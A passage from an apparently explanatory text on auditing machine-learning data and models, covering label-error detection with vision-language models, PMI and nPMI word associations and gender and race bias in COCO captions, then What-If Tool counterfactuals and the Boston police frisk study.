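| Those that all 66 models get wrong | 1,892 | 61% | about 21% |

Flagging an image only when every model disagrees with its label produces a short list on which most of the labels are wrong, but it misses nearly four in five of the wrong labels. The list would suit a team that wants a few clear cases, while one that wants clean test data would have to examine far more images.

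Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can be used to check a dataset's labels without having learned from them. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, combined four of these models with confident learning and another error-finding method, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combination found 38 wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 test set and flagged 1,325 images as missing a label. Many of those 1,325 were probably ambiguous pictures of one object. Pang and colleagues note that in datasets with few classes, an extra label often reflects uncertainty, as with a handwritten digit that the models rated 54% likely to be a 9 and 46% likely to be a 4.

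Each of the four models alone matched the human checkers' judgments on only 70% to 82% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the combination matched them on 98%. More than 99% of the original labels are right, so most of the labels that any one model flagged as wrong would have been correct. The combination was much less useful on Quick, Draw!, where it flagged missing labels in all 2,500 sketches that Pang and colleagues tested.

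Newer models do better but still miss many errors. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge ImageNet labels and counted a label as wrong only when both rejected it. On images that many classifiers had got wrong, the two models found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they rejected were indeed wrong. On a random sample of 292 images, which better resembles the images in the "correct" cells, they found 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong. The 47% is uncertain because the sample contained only about 32 wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues' annotators reconsidered difficult images on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, an older model. They accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and had been right in the other half.

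## Measuring which words and labels occur together in image datasets

An image dataset can associate women with kitchens and men with surfboards even when every label is correct, so relabelling would not help. Know Your Data lets users look for such patterns by counting how often two properties occur together.

### Signals and the relations table

TensorFlow's catalogue lists 123,287 captioned images for COCO Captions, far fewer than the 300,000 or more that Díaz and Denton mention. The larger figure probably includes images whose captions COCO's creators withhold for testing.

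Besides caption words, the signals include the image file's resolution and aspect ratio, and properties that software computes from the picture, such as its sharpness and whether it contains a face. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) used Know Your Data to compare three popular datasets and found that Google's OpenImages V4 had the highest share of images with faces and ImageNet the lowest.

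In the relations tab, a user might put all caption words in the rows and gendered words in the columns. Blue cells mark pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict, and orange cells mark pairs that occur together less often. Clicking on a cell shows the images with that pair. Users can also type part of a word to keep only the rows that contain it. They need a filter like this because OpenImages alone has nearly 20,000 labels, which would make almost 200 million pairs.

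### From counts to nPMI

Let n be the number of captions, c(x) and c(y) the numbers that contain each of two words, and c(x, y) the number that contain both. If the words were unrelated, the expected number of captions with both would be:

E = c(x) × c(y) / n

The ratio of the observed count to the expected count is:

R = c(x, y) / E

In COCO Captions, "attractive" occurs 12 times with male words ("male", "man" or "boy"), against about 60 expected by chance, so R is 12/60, or 0.2. With female words it occurs 2.62 times as often as expected. A caption with a female word was therefore about 13 times (2.62/0.2) as likely to include "attractive" as one with a male word. R adjusts for the fact that COCO contains more men than women, which would make many neutral words look masculine in raw counts.

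Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio:

PMI = log₂ R

A pair that occurs as often as expected has a PMI of 0. Twice as often gives 1, and half as often gives −1. For "attractive", the PMI is about −2.3 with male words and 1.4 with female words. Normalised PMI, or nPMI, also takes account of how common the pair is. If p(x, y) is the share of captions that contain both words, then:

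nPMI = PMI / −log₂ p(x, y)

The nPMI is 1 if the two words only occur together and 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance. It approaches −1 as they occur together less and less often. For the 123,287 images, with five captions each, the nPMI of "attractive" and the male words is about −0.15.

Dividing in this way lowers the scores of rare pairs. Two pairs that occur four times as often as expected each have a PMI of 2. If one appears in 1 caption out of 16, its nPMI is 0.5. If the other appears in 1 out of 1,024, its nPMI is 0.2.

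Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They took the labels that software had predicted for OpenImages pictures, scored each label's association with "woman" and with "man", and ranked the labels by the difference between the two scores. The table gives the number of images carrying the rarest and the most common of the top 100 labels under three measures:

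| Measure | Rarest label | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the label's share of images | 6,104 | 785,045 |
| PMI | 15 | 10,551 |
| nPMI | 34 | 270,748 |

The simple difference in shares favoured common labels such as "Happiness" and "Fashion". PMI favoured rare ones such as "Dido Flip", a hairstyle label on 140 images, while nPMI picked out both "Dido Flip" and "Long Hair", which is on 56,832. Aka and colleagues trace the trouble with PMI to small counts. A label that occurs in 20 pictures of women and one of a man has a ratio of 20 to 1, but one more picture of a man would halve it. They preferred nPMI for this reason, although its top 100 still included labels that occurred with one of the two genders in a single image. (The formula in their appendix lacks the minus sign, which would make every positive association negative.)

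The relations tab also has a smoothing setting. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes a common form of smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 captions mention a woman, and a word appears in just one caption, which is among those 10,000. Its ratio is 10. Adding 1 to each of the four counts (captions with and without the word, with and without a woman) cuts the ratio to 6.7. If the word had appeared in 1,000 captions, all mentioning a woman, the ratio would stay at almost 10.

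### Activities, attractiveness and age in COCO Captions

Díaz, Denton and Hanna used captions rather than Cloud Vision signals because the free-form sentences gave them plenty of text. To find activities, they kept only the rows containing "-ing" and compared them with gendered words. This crude filter includes nouns such as "building" and misses captions like "a woman cooks dinner", but it immediately showed strong associations. "Shopping" and "cooking" occurred at a higher rate with "woman" or "women", and "skateboarding", "surfing" and "snowboarding" with "man" or "men".

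The researchers then examined words about appearance, prompted by media scholars' work on the "male gaze", the habit of presenting women as objects of desire. "Attractive", "beautiful", "pretty" and "sexy" were overrepresented in descriptions of women compared with men. Nobody had asked the people in the pictures their gender, so the table compares descriptions of people the annotators took to be women with descriptions of people they took to be men.

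For age, the team compared "elderly", "old" and "older" with words for movement. Captions about activities rarely described anyone as old, and the three words tended not to occur with physical activities. A ratio alone can hide this scarcity. If "elderly" appeared in 100 of 600,000 captions and "running" in 6,000, chance would predict one caption with both. One such caption would then give a neutral ratio of 1, even though the dataset would have almost no examples from which a model could learn what elderly runners look like.

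### Why rebalancing addresses only part of the bias

An association can come from the choice of photographs or from the way annotators described them. Suppose a dataset has 85 photographs of men skateboarding and 15 of women. Adding 70 photographs of women skateboarding would make the numbers equal and remove the association. Díaz and Denton call this "dataset balancing" and suggest it for activities.

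Balancing helps much less with words like "attractive". Suppose annotators use the word for 52 of every 1,000 women and 4 of every 1,000 men, roughly the 13-to-1 difference in COCO. Doubling the photographs of men would double the number of men called attractive, but the rate would still be 4 in 1,000 because annotators with the same habits would label the new pictures. A team could equalise the counts by searching for men whom annotators called attractive, but the annotators would still judge the next man and woman differently. Díaz and Denton therefore suggest giving annotators guidelines on how to describe people.

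The relations table cannot show why "cooking" occurs more often with women than with men. Women may have been cooking in more of the photographs, or annotators may have written "cooking" for a woman at a stove and "standing in a kitchen" for a man. Díaz and Denton acknowledge the same uncertainty about age. COCO may contain few older people, or annotators may have left out their age.

### The locomotives behind "old" and "running"

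"Old" and "running" had a negative association in the table, which looks like a shortage of older runners. The researchers opened the pictures in that cell and found several locomotives but no older people. Annotators used "old" more often than "young" for things other than people, such as clothes and belongings, and evidently used "running" for trains.

The locomotives distort both counts in the ratio. Suppose the two words occurred together 20 times when chance predicted 50, a ratio of 0.4. If all 20 pictures show trains, none shows an older runner described as "old", so 0.4 understates the shortage. But the 50 is also too high, because it counts every old truck and old coat. If only one "old" in 25 describes a person, chance would predict two older runners, and finding none would happen about one time in seven. The data would then be too thin to show that older people are missing from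 running in particular, rather than from the captions in general.

Using PMI or nPMI would not have helped, since both start from the same counts. The mistake became clear on opening the cell, where a viewer can see that a picture shows a locomotive and not an elderly runner. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), which lists Know Your Data among its tools for exploring datasets, also recommends looking at individual examples as well as statistics. However, the cell would not include a picture of an older runner captioned "a man running in a park", because the caption doesn't mention his age.

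### What captions leave out

Race is even harder to study through captions than age. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, estimated that COCO's annotators used a racial term for 0.54% of the people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white. Counting these terms would miss nearly everybody and misrepresent the proportions. At these rates, if a collection had 7.5 white people for every Black person, its captions would contain more than twice as many racial terms for Black people as for white people.

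Zhao and colleagues therefore had people label the pictures by hand. From COCO's 2014 validation set they selected 28,315 people in 15,762 images, each person large enough in the image to judge. Three paid online workers labelled each person's gender and their skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale from dermatology, or marked "unsure". Lighter-skinned people (types 1 to 3) made up 61.0% of the total and darker-skinned people (types 4 to 6) 8.1%, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Only 226 images, or 1.4%, were of darker-skinned women. Skin colour in a photograph is only a rough guide to race. Although 77% of the workers were white, pairs of workers from different racial groups disagreed about as much as pairs from the same group.

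Zhao and colleagues also used the hand labels to check gender labels derived from captions. Earlier researchers had labelled an image male or female if its captions mentioned only a man or only a woman. Of 5,413 such labels, only 1.4% contradicted the hand labels. Another 32.3% were on images that Zhao and colleagues thought nobody could reliably assign to one gender, often because the person was too small or the picture included both men and women. The captions supplied a correct label for only a third of the 10,780 images that the workers had labelled. This suggests that captions seldom name the wrong gender but leave out most of the people whose gender a viewer would feel able to judge.

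Zhao and colleagues used recorded skin colour to test whether annotators described similar pictures differently depending on the skin colour of the people in them. They covered the people in each image, matched images of darker-skinned people with images of lighter-skinned people in similar surroundings, and kept the closest 40% of the pairs, 876 images in all. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the surroundings scored 44.7%, no better than guessing given its margin of error, while one that used the captions scored 68.9%. Racial terms account for some of that difference, but a classifier limited to 100 common words, with no racial terms, still scored 61.8%.

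This comparison is better evidence of bias in the descriptions than a table of word pairs, because the scenes were alike. But the scenes were matched only on their surroundings, so differences in what people were wearing or doing could explain some of the difference between the captions.

### Computed signals and perceived gender

Cloud Vision signals can fill some of the gaps in captions, since they don't depend on what an annotator chose to mention. But a relations table built on them counts a model's predictions. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of women holding spatulas and 100 of men, and a recognition model that associates kitchens with women detects all the women's spatulas but misses a quarter of the men's. The table would count 100 spatulas with women and 75 with men, and the difference would come from the model. The comparison of faces in OpenImages and ImageNet has the same weakness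 on a larger scale, because a detector that misses small or turned faces would produce a lower figure for the dataset with more of them.

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), a guide to auditing how datasets represent people, asks auditors to record whether each analysis uses the data directly or relies on a classifier's inference. It notes that few of its listed image analyses use the image directly. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), the measured bias may also change if the model used to measure it was trained on data very similar to one of the datasets under study.

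Gender labels can be annotators' guesses. *REVISE* (Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky, 2020) found many people in OpenImages who were too small for anyone to judge their gender, yet annotators had labelled them male 69% of the time, especially on outdoor sports fields. OpenImages contains more men than women, so the overall proportion may be roughly right, but guesses based on the setting can create the association between men and sport that an auditor is looking for. When Zhao and colleagues had workers label gender in COCO, the workers disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces and people whose looks did not fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair.

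"Woman" in a relations table therefore means that an annotator perceived and described someone as a woman. The category is reasonable for studying how annotators write about women. But because nobody recorded how the people in the photographs identify themselves, it is a poor way to count the women in a dataset, or the people who are neither men nor women.

### REVISE and cues spread through the picture

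REVISE, which Wang and colleagues built at Princeton, looks for many of the same patterns as Know Your Data but runs in a notebook on the user's own dataset. It covers objects, gender and geography, and flags unusual patterns automatically, so users don't have to suspect a particular pair first. They still have to decide which patterns are a problem, and several of the measures rely on pretrained models that may be biased themselves.

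REVISE also measures more than whether two things occur in the same image. In COCO, it measured how much of the picture each object fills and put 77% of the aeroplanes in its largest size class, because few of the photographs showed planes far off in the sky. In OpenImages pictures that included an organ, men were more likely than women to be playing it. A table of word pairs would not distinguish a person playing an organ from a person beside one. Wang and colleagues also had REVISE suggest searches for new pictures. To find smaller planes, for example, it suggested searching for aeroplanes with mountains or surfboards.

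Zhao and colleagues applied REVISE to their skin-colour labels. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appeared more than 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people were in about seven times as many images overall, so the ratio was a little under twice what chance would predict.

Even a complete table of objects would miss some of the differences. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict the gender label of a picture after removing various parts of it. On COCO, where the labels came from the captions, they obtained these results:

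| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The picture with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints and facial features | 64.8% |
| Only the average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

The average colour of an image, expressed as three numbers, predicted the gender of the person in it better than guessing, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were close to the camera. Someone inspecting caption words or objects would not think to check average colour.

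These results also suggest that rebalancing alone would not remove all the bias from the photographs. Meister and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the covering experiments with equal numbers of men and women. A team could also balance how often men and women appear in sports scenes and kitchens, and still leave differences in pose, distance and colour. They consider it largely infeasible to remove every cue, partly because a model may need some of them to recognise objects. They recommend building models that work well despite such differences and checking the results for each group separately. They do not claim that every cue leads a model to treat men and women differently, and a weak colour cue may well have no effect on a model that has better evidence.

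### Auditing larger image-text collections

COCO is small compared with the web collections that developers now use to train models on images and text. Published uses of Know Your Data on such collections seem to be rare, and *GELDA* (2023) notes that the tool worked only on TensorFlow's image datasets. GELDA uses a language model to propose attributes to check and other models to label the images for those attributes. It needs no existing annotations but loses some accuracy.

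Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, used hand labelling to examine a sample of Google's Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million pictures and descriptions gathered automatically from the web. Workers labelled 35,347 people in 18,889 of the images. They classed 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women as doing sport, and 21% of the men and 42.8% of the women as posing. The workers judged these activities from the pictures, so the link between men and sport in this dataset does not depend on the wording of the captions.

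Garcia and colleagues concluded that the web collection was less balanced than COCO, based on these figures:

| | COCO | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.4% | 63.6% |
| Women | 23.7% | 35.1% |
| Lighter skin | 61.0% | 79.7% |
| Darker skin | 8.1% | 15.7% |

The gaps in percentage points are wider in Conceptual Captions. But the COCO workers left far more people unclassified, including about a quarter whose gender they marked "unsure", and this lowers all the COCO percentages. The ratios are higher in COCO, which has 2.0 men per woman against 1.8 in Conceptual Captions, and 7.5 lighter-skinned people per darker-skinned person against 5.1.

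The workers' agreement also varied with the question. Garcia and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 for gender and 0.65 for activity, but 0.24 for the six skin types. Merging the six types into lighter and darker raised it to 0.59. An association between skin type and activity would therefore be based on much less certain labels than one between gender and activity, even if the two had the same nPMI.

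Annotators labelled less than 1% of the Conceptual Captions images by hand. For collections too large to label, Díaz and colleagues propose checking first whether people appear at all, then asking narrower questions about who they are and what appears with them. They narrow the search this way since testing every possible association would produce too many results to read. When they tried this on C4, a large collection of web text, "dementia" and "degeneration" were among the words most associated with old age.

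## Changing an example and finding its nearest counterfactual

Someone who has a model can test how it treats men and women by changing one recorded fact about a person and running the model again. This is more direct than inspecting the training data, because a dataset that associates men with surfing and women with cooking does not show how a model trained on it will treat either group. The What-If Tool's Datapoint Editor allows such edits and can also find a similar person for whom the model's prediction differs. Wexler and colleagues call this person a counterfactual, but warn that the term can be confusing because other researchers use it differently.

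### Four meanings of "counterfactual"

Four different things go by the name, and each answers a different question:

| Meaning | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | What would the model answer if this value were different? | The same example with a value changed by hand |
| Nearest counterfactual | Which similar example gets a different answer? | An existing example from the loaded data |
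| Generated counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the answer? | An artificial example found by a search |
| Causal counterfactual | What would have happened if one fact had been different? | The example with that fact changed, along with everything it would have affected |

In the census demonstration, Wexler and colleagues edited the data for a person whom the neural network had scored 0.336, a "no" at the default threshold. They raised the person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 and reran the network, and the score rose to 0.991. The linear classifier, which they had loaded for comparison, predicted "yes" both before and after the edit. Users can also delete a value, replace an image, or duplicate an example to compare several small edits with the original, and none of these changes retrains the model.

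For the same person, the tool's nearest counterfactual was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had a capital gain of zero. This seems odd, because editing the person's gain to a much larger value had also produced a "yes". The neighbour's age and hours could have accounted for its "yes", but Wexler and colleagues varied the capital gain over its whole range and found that the network was less likely to predict "yes" for a small gain than for none. A user can make a similar check by copying the neighbour's values onto the original person one at a time.

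The nearest counterfactual only has to have a different prediction, and that prediction may be wrong. Google PAIR says that any other class will do if the model has more than two. If the model predicts a number, the two predictions must differ by at least one standard deviation of all the predictions, unless the user sets a different amount. When two models are loaded, the user chooses which one's predictions to use, according to Google's *Find a Counterfactual*. The choice matters for the census person because the linear classifier had already predicted "yes", so its nearest counterfactual would be somebody for whom it predicted "no".

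Wexler and colleagues took the term from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), whose *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. A refused loan applicant might learn that a certain higher income would have been enough. Their method does not look for an existing person with that income. It searches for an altered example x′ that minimises:

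λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original example, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the desired score and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score and the second penalises large changes. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to the target.

A generated example can be closer to the original than anyone in the data. For the census person, a search might stop at the lowest capital gain that brings the score up to 0.5, even if nobody reported that figure. But a search can also produce a combination that no real person has, such as a 20-year-old with a doctorate and 15 years of experience. An existing neighbour avoids this, but may differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the changed answer. *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (2024) reports over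 120 known generation methods and treats the What-If Tool's as one of three widely used ones.

The causal meaning comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it requires a model of how the facts about a person affect each other. Suppose someone has 12 years of education and an income of $40,000, and that income in thousands of dollars is twice the years of education plus a personal amount U. Pearl's method first calculates U from the person's actual education and income, which gives 40 − 24 = 16. It then sets education to 16 years and recalculates income as 32 + 16, or $48,000. Editing education in the What-If Tool would leave income at $40,000. A loan model that used only income would therefore give the same score after the edit, but a higher score for the causal counterfactual.

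### How the tool measures distance

To find the nearest counterfactual, the tool needs a single figure for how different two people are. Wexler and colleagues calculate a distance for each feature and then combine them. For a numeric feature j, they divide the difference between the two values by the feature's standard deviation in the loaded data:

dⱼ = |xⱼ − zⱼ| / σⱼ

For a categorical feature, the distance is zero if the two values match. If they differ, it is the probability that two examples picked at random would share a value:

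dⱼ = Σ pᵥ²

where pᵥ is the share of examples with value v. The default total, called the L1 distance, is the sum of the feature distances. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, an option that early users requested.

L1 and L2 distance can give different nearest neighbours. Suppose one candidate differs from the selected person by 0.5 on each of three features, and another differs by 1.2 on a single feature. The second candidate is nearer by L1 distance (1.2 against 1.5), but the first is nearer by L2 distance (0.87 against 1.2), because L2 penalises one large difference more heavily than several small ones.

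In a dataset that is 67% men and 33% women, a difference in sex adds 0.67² + 0.33², or about 0.56, to the distance between two examples. If the standard deviation of age is 14 years, an age difference of about eight years adds the same amount. A difference in a feature with 500 equally common values adds only 500 × (1/500)², or 0.002, so a difference in sex counts about 280 times as much.

An independent implementation of the method in R follows the same rule, and its documentation, *counterfactuals* (2023), calls the measure a slightly adapted Gower distance. The ordinary Gower distance divides numeric differences by the feature's range and counts every categorical difference as 1, so a feature with 500 values would carry as much weight as sex. Wexler and colleagues' adaptation gives a categorical difference more weight when most examples share the same value and less when they rarely do.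 This is reasonable for finding similar people, because two people will often differ on a feature with 500 values. But it also means that a person and the nearest counterfactual will often differ on such features, whether or not the features matter much to the model.

The distance measure may have affected the result in the demonstration in Wexler's launch post. The model predicted with 73% confidence that one person earned more than $50,000, and the nearest person with the opposite prediction was slightly different in age and had another occupation. If a dataset had 14 equally common occupations, a different occupation would add 0.07 to the distance, about an eighth as much as a different sex. The occupation may well have changed the prediction, but the measure also places a person with another occupation nearer than an otherwise identical person of the other sex.

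Extreme values have a similar effect on numeric features. A few capital gains of up to $100,000 inflate the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks every other difference. If the standard deviation were $7,500, the gap between $3,411 and zero would add only 0.45 to the distance, even though it separates someone with an investment profit from the 90% who reported none.

The categorical rule also puts any two different values of a feature the same distance apart, so a bachelor's degree is as far from a master's as from a primary education. The counterfactual tool from the software company Seldon can avoid this by learning how similar two categories are, either from the other features or from the model's predictions. On the census data, this places education levels on a scale from high-school dropouts to people with doctorates. What-If Tool users can also supply their own distance, but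 only by writing code in the notebook version.

### The Boston police study

Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the nearest counterfactual to study police stops. Kumar, Tang and Zhong (2018), in *Machine Learning Analysis on the Fairness of the Boston Police Department*, used 152,230 records of encounters between 2011 and 2015, which the department had released after a request from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They trained a linear classifier to predict whether the officer had frisked or searched the person. It used nine features: sex, age group, race, complexion, history with the police, date, police district, the reason for the encounter and the officer's ID number. The students hoped that a model imitating the officers would reveal how the officers decided.

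According to Wexler and colleagues, the students had not planned to look closely at the officer's identity until they saw that, for many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer and the date and time. Wexler and colleagues write that changing the officer alone could flip many predictions, and that the students concluded that this feature mattered most. The students' own account is slightly weaker, reporting that "some" pairs differed only in the officer, and the pair they print also differs in the date. Neither account gives a count. Counting the pairs would have been laborious because users could not export nearest counterfactuals from the tool, as its makers confirmed in July 2020 on Google's *What-If Tool* discussion group.

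#### Whether the officer caused the flips

The model gave different answers to the two records in the printed pair, so the officer, the date or both must have caused the difference. The students ruled out the date because a model trained without it had almost the same confusion matrix, with no figure changing by more than 0.5 percentage points. But if dates raise some people's scores and lower others', many individual predictions could change while the totals barely move. Changing only the officer on one of the two records and rerunning the model would have shown whether the officer alone explained the difference in that pair.

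Wexler and colleagues report that the students edited records by hand, concentrating on people with scores close to 0.5. Small changes easily flip such records. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip just as a move from 0.1 to 0.9 does, so a list of flips shows little about how strongly the officer's identity affected the scores.

#### Whether the officer mattered most

The distance measure gave the officer's identity a large advantage over other features. All nine features were categorical, including the date, which the students' code stored as text. The students' counts for 50,000 test records make it possible to calculate how much a difference in five of the features adds to the distance. The last two rows rest on assumptions:

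| Feature that differs | Distance added |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.79 |
| History with the police | 0.58 |
| Race | 0.41 |
| Age group | 0.31 |
| Complexion | 0.26 |
| Officer, if 500 officers filed equal numbers of records | 0.002 |
| Date, if all 1,826 days were equally common | 0.0005 |

On these figures, a record with a different officer and date is 0.0025 away, while one with the same officer and date but a different race is 0.41 away, more than 160 times as far. If both had the opposite prediction, the tool would show only the first, and the user would not learn that changing the person's race could also reverse the prediction.

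Ordinary Gower distance would reduce this advantage but not remove it. Two records picked at random rarely share an officer, so almost any neighbour will have a different one. The tool ignores features whose values are all unique, such as row numbers, but officers and dates recur, so it still counts them. How often the officer differs is therefore poor evidence of its importance compared with race, sex or age.

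The students had better evidence from a different test. They replaced every officer number with the same word, retrained the model and scored it on about 32,000 records not used in training. The share of all records that it correctly identified as frisks or searches fell from 17.5% to 12.9%, and its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.3%. When they repeated this for each of the other eight features, accuracy never fell by more than two points. The officer's identity evidently carried information that the others lacked, and this result does not depend on the distance measure.

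But retraining without a feature understates its importance when another feature carries similar information. Removing race made almost no difference to the students' model, which still had complexion and police district as inputs. The model had no comparable substitute for the officer's identity. The test therefore shows that the officer's identity was hard to replace, but not that it influenced the predictions more than race did.

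#### Whether the model describes the police

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their model might not represent the officers' behaviour well. Their report leaves the placeholder "X%" where its accuracy should be, but their results give 71.5%, which is modestly better than the roughly 65% a program would get by always answering "no". The model also missed half of the frisks and searches. A flipped prediction therefore shows how a rather inaccurate model of the officers responds to a change, and the officers themselves may have responded differently.

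The officer's number may also reflect circumstances nobody recorded. An officer who looks for illegal guns at night will probably frisk more people than one who patrols a shopping street by day, even if each would do the same in the other's place. Wexler and colleagues list the time of the encounter among the model's inputs, but the students note that every record gives it as midnight, so the model could not distinguish day from night. The recorded reasons were often uninformative too. According to the ACLU (2021), officers gave the reason as "investigate person" in three-quarters of Boston's reports from 2007 to 2010.

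Officers may also have differed in what they recorded. The Boston Police Department (2014) explained in *Boston Police Commissioner Announces Field Interrogation and Observation (FIO) Study Results* that officers filed these reports for consensual encounters as well as for stops and frisks. The records also include people whom an officer only observed, and the students counted them as "not frisked". An officer who reported every observation would therefore appear less inclined to frisk than one who reported only the frisks.

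Arrests could distort the comparison in a similar way. Police officials told the ACLU that officers did not file a report when an encounter ended in an arrest. If that practice continued after 2010, officers whose searches often uncovered weapons would have fewer searches on record than officers who searched just as often and found nothing.

Kumar and colleagues' data support the claim that recorded frisks and searches varied from officer to officer in ways the other features did not explain, but they do not show that a particular person would have gone unsearched if another officer had been there. To come closer to showing that, a researcher would have to compare officers who worked in the same area at the same hours.

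### Objections to changing only race or sex

Wexler and colleagues suggest asking whether a woman refused a loan would have received it "if she were male instead of female". Users can make this edit in seconds with the What-If Tool, but a change to sex is harder to interpret than a change to capital gain.

#### Features that stay the same

A model can treat men and women differently without using the sex column. The census data include each person's family relationship, and married men appear there as "Husband". Suppose a model adds points for "Husband" and ignores sex. Changing a married man's sex to female leaves his score the same, so the test doesn't detect that the extra points go to men.

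The test can also flag a model whose overall results are equal for men and women. If the designers gave women extra points to offset the husbands' advantage, changing the sex column would alter every score, even if men and women had the same average. Editing one column shows how the model uses that column, which may differ from how the whole model treats the group.

The students had the same problem in Boston when they set everyone's race to a single value and reran the model, because each person kept their original complexion and police district. If a model added 1 point to the scores of dark-skinned Black people, 0.4 through the race column and 0.6 through the complexion column, changing race alone would reveal only the 0.4.

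#### People who could not exist

Changing the husband's sex also creates a female "Husband", which the model has probably hardly ever seen in training. Its score may be a poor guide to how the model treats real women, because a neural network can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar combinations and there are no real cases to check the score against.

One of the Boston edits shows how unreliable such results can be. When Kumar and colleagues changed everyone's complexion to "Ruddy", the share of people the model predicted officers would frisk or search rose from 27.4% to 45.9%. Only 34 of the 50,000 records originally had that complexion, so the edit applied a weight learned from a small number of people to everyone.

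Comparing two existing people avoids impossible combinations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing one thing. The man most similar to a given woman will usually differ from her in other ways too, and any of those differences could explain a different prediction.

#### What it means to change someone's race

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to this kind of edit in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues against treating race as a property that an investigator could switch while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. On her account, race is a social category, made up partly of how a society treats people and the meaning it attaches to their neighbourhoods, schools and names. Removing all of those to isolate "race itself" removes much of what race is. To call a decision discriminatory,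 an investigator therefore needs an account of what the category means and what fair treatment would be, and comparing the original person with the edited one cannot supply either.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply a similar argument to machine learning in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. A statement such as "she would have got the loan if she had been white" can be true or false only if there is a definite situation in which she is white. They argue that social categories often do not allow this kind of manipulation. The white version of the applicant might or might not have the same parents, address and work history, and each possibility describes a different person. Editing one cell of a table picks one of these possibilities without anyone noticing the choice.

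### What these tests can still show

Even without a theory of race or sex, an edit can show whether the model's output depends on a particular column. If a bank has promised not to use sex in its lending decisions, one score that changes when only the sex column changes is enough to show that its model uses sex anyway. This doesn't require a claim about what would have happened to the applicant, which is what Kasirzadeh and Smart dispute. A score that stays the same proves much less, because the model may be using "Husband" as a proxy for sex.

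Software companies still recommend such tests. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* suggests changing sensitive attributes such as gender and ethnicity and watching whether the prediction changes. The tool it describes can also generate sets of examples that alter a prediction with minimal changes. *Fairness*, a part of Google's online machine-learning course, uses the term "counterfactual fairness" when a model gives the same prediction to two examples that differ only in a sensitive attribute. In Google's example, only 6% of a set of college applicants have demographic information on record, so the check can cover only a small part of the data.

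Another reply to Kohler-Hausmann is that decision-makers respond to what they perceive, which an experimenter can vary. Researchers have sent employers identical job applications under names that suggest different races. The names change only what the employer is likely to believe about the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they do so by isolating an effect of race from its social meaning. The comparison is simpler with a model in one respect, because the investigator knows exactly which inputs it receives. But if those inputs include a name, address or school, someone still has to decide whether it should change along with race.

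Causal models make that decision explicit. Suppose an analyst believes that women in a dataset work four fewer hours a week than they would if they were men, because of how their society divides housework. For a woman who works 38 hours, the causal counterfactual is a man who works 42, whereas a simple edit of her sex would produce a man who works 38. The analyst can then run the model being tested on the causal counterfactual, which adjusts one of the proxies for sex that the simple edit leaves unchanged.

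Researchers have also combined causal models with nearest neighbours to test past decisions for discrimination. The older method, situation testing, takes a woman who was refused and compares the refusal rate among the women most similar to her with the rate among the men most similar to her. The causal version instead uses the men most similar to her male counterfactual, the record the causal model predicts she would have if she were a man. Suppose she works 38 hours a week and the model predicts that she would work 42 as a man. If a bank refused 60% of women who worked about 38 hours, 50% of men who worked about 38 and 30% of men who worked about 42, situation testing would find a gap of 10 percentage points and the causal version a gap of 30. Both methods use several real people rather than one edited record, so they depend less on a single odd case.

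The larger gap depends on the assumed four hours. An analyst who thought that women's shorter hours reflected free choice would not adjust them and would report a gap of 10 points from the same records. An analyst cannot choose between the two from the data alone, which show how many hours people worked but not how many they would have worked in a different society. Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to the causal version, because the analyst has to specify which parts of a woman's life would change if she were a man and which would stay the same.

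## Plotting a prediction against one feature

Editing a feature by hand shows the model's prediction at one new value. A partial dependence plot repeats the edit over a range of values and charts the results, so a user can see whether the score rises steadily, levels off or reverses. The What-If Tool draws these plots for one selected example or as an average over all loaded examples.

### One example and the average

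Let rᵢ be all the features of example i except the one on the chart, and let f(v, rᵢ) be the model's output when that feature has the value v. The curve for one example is:

Cᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

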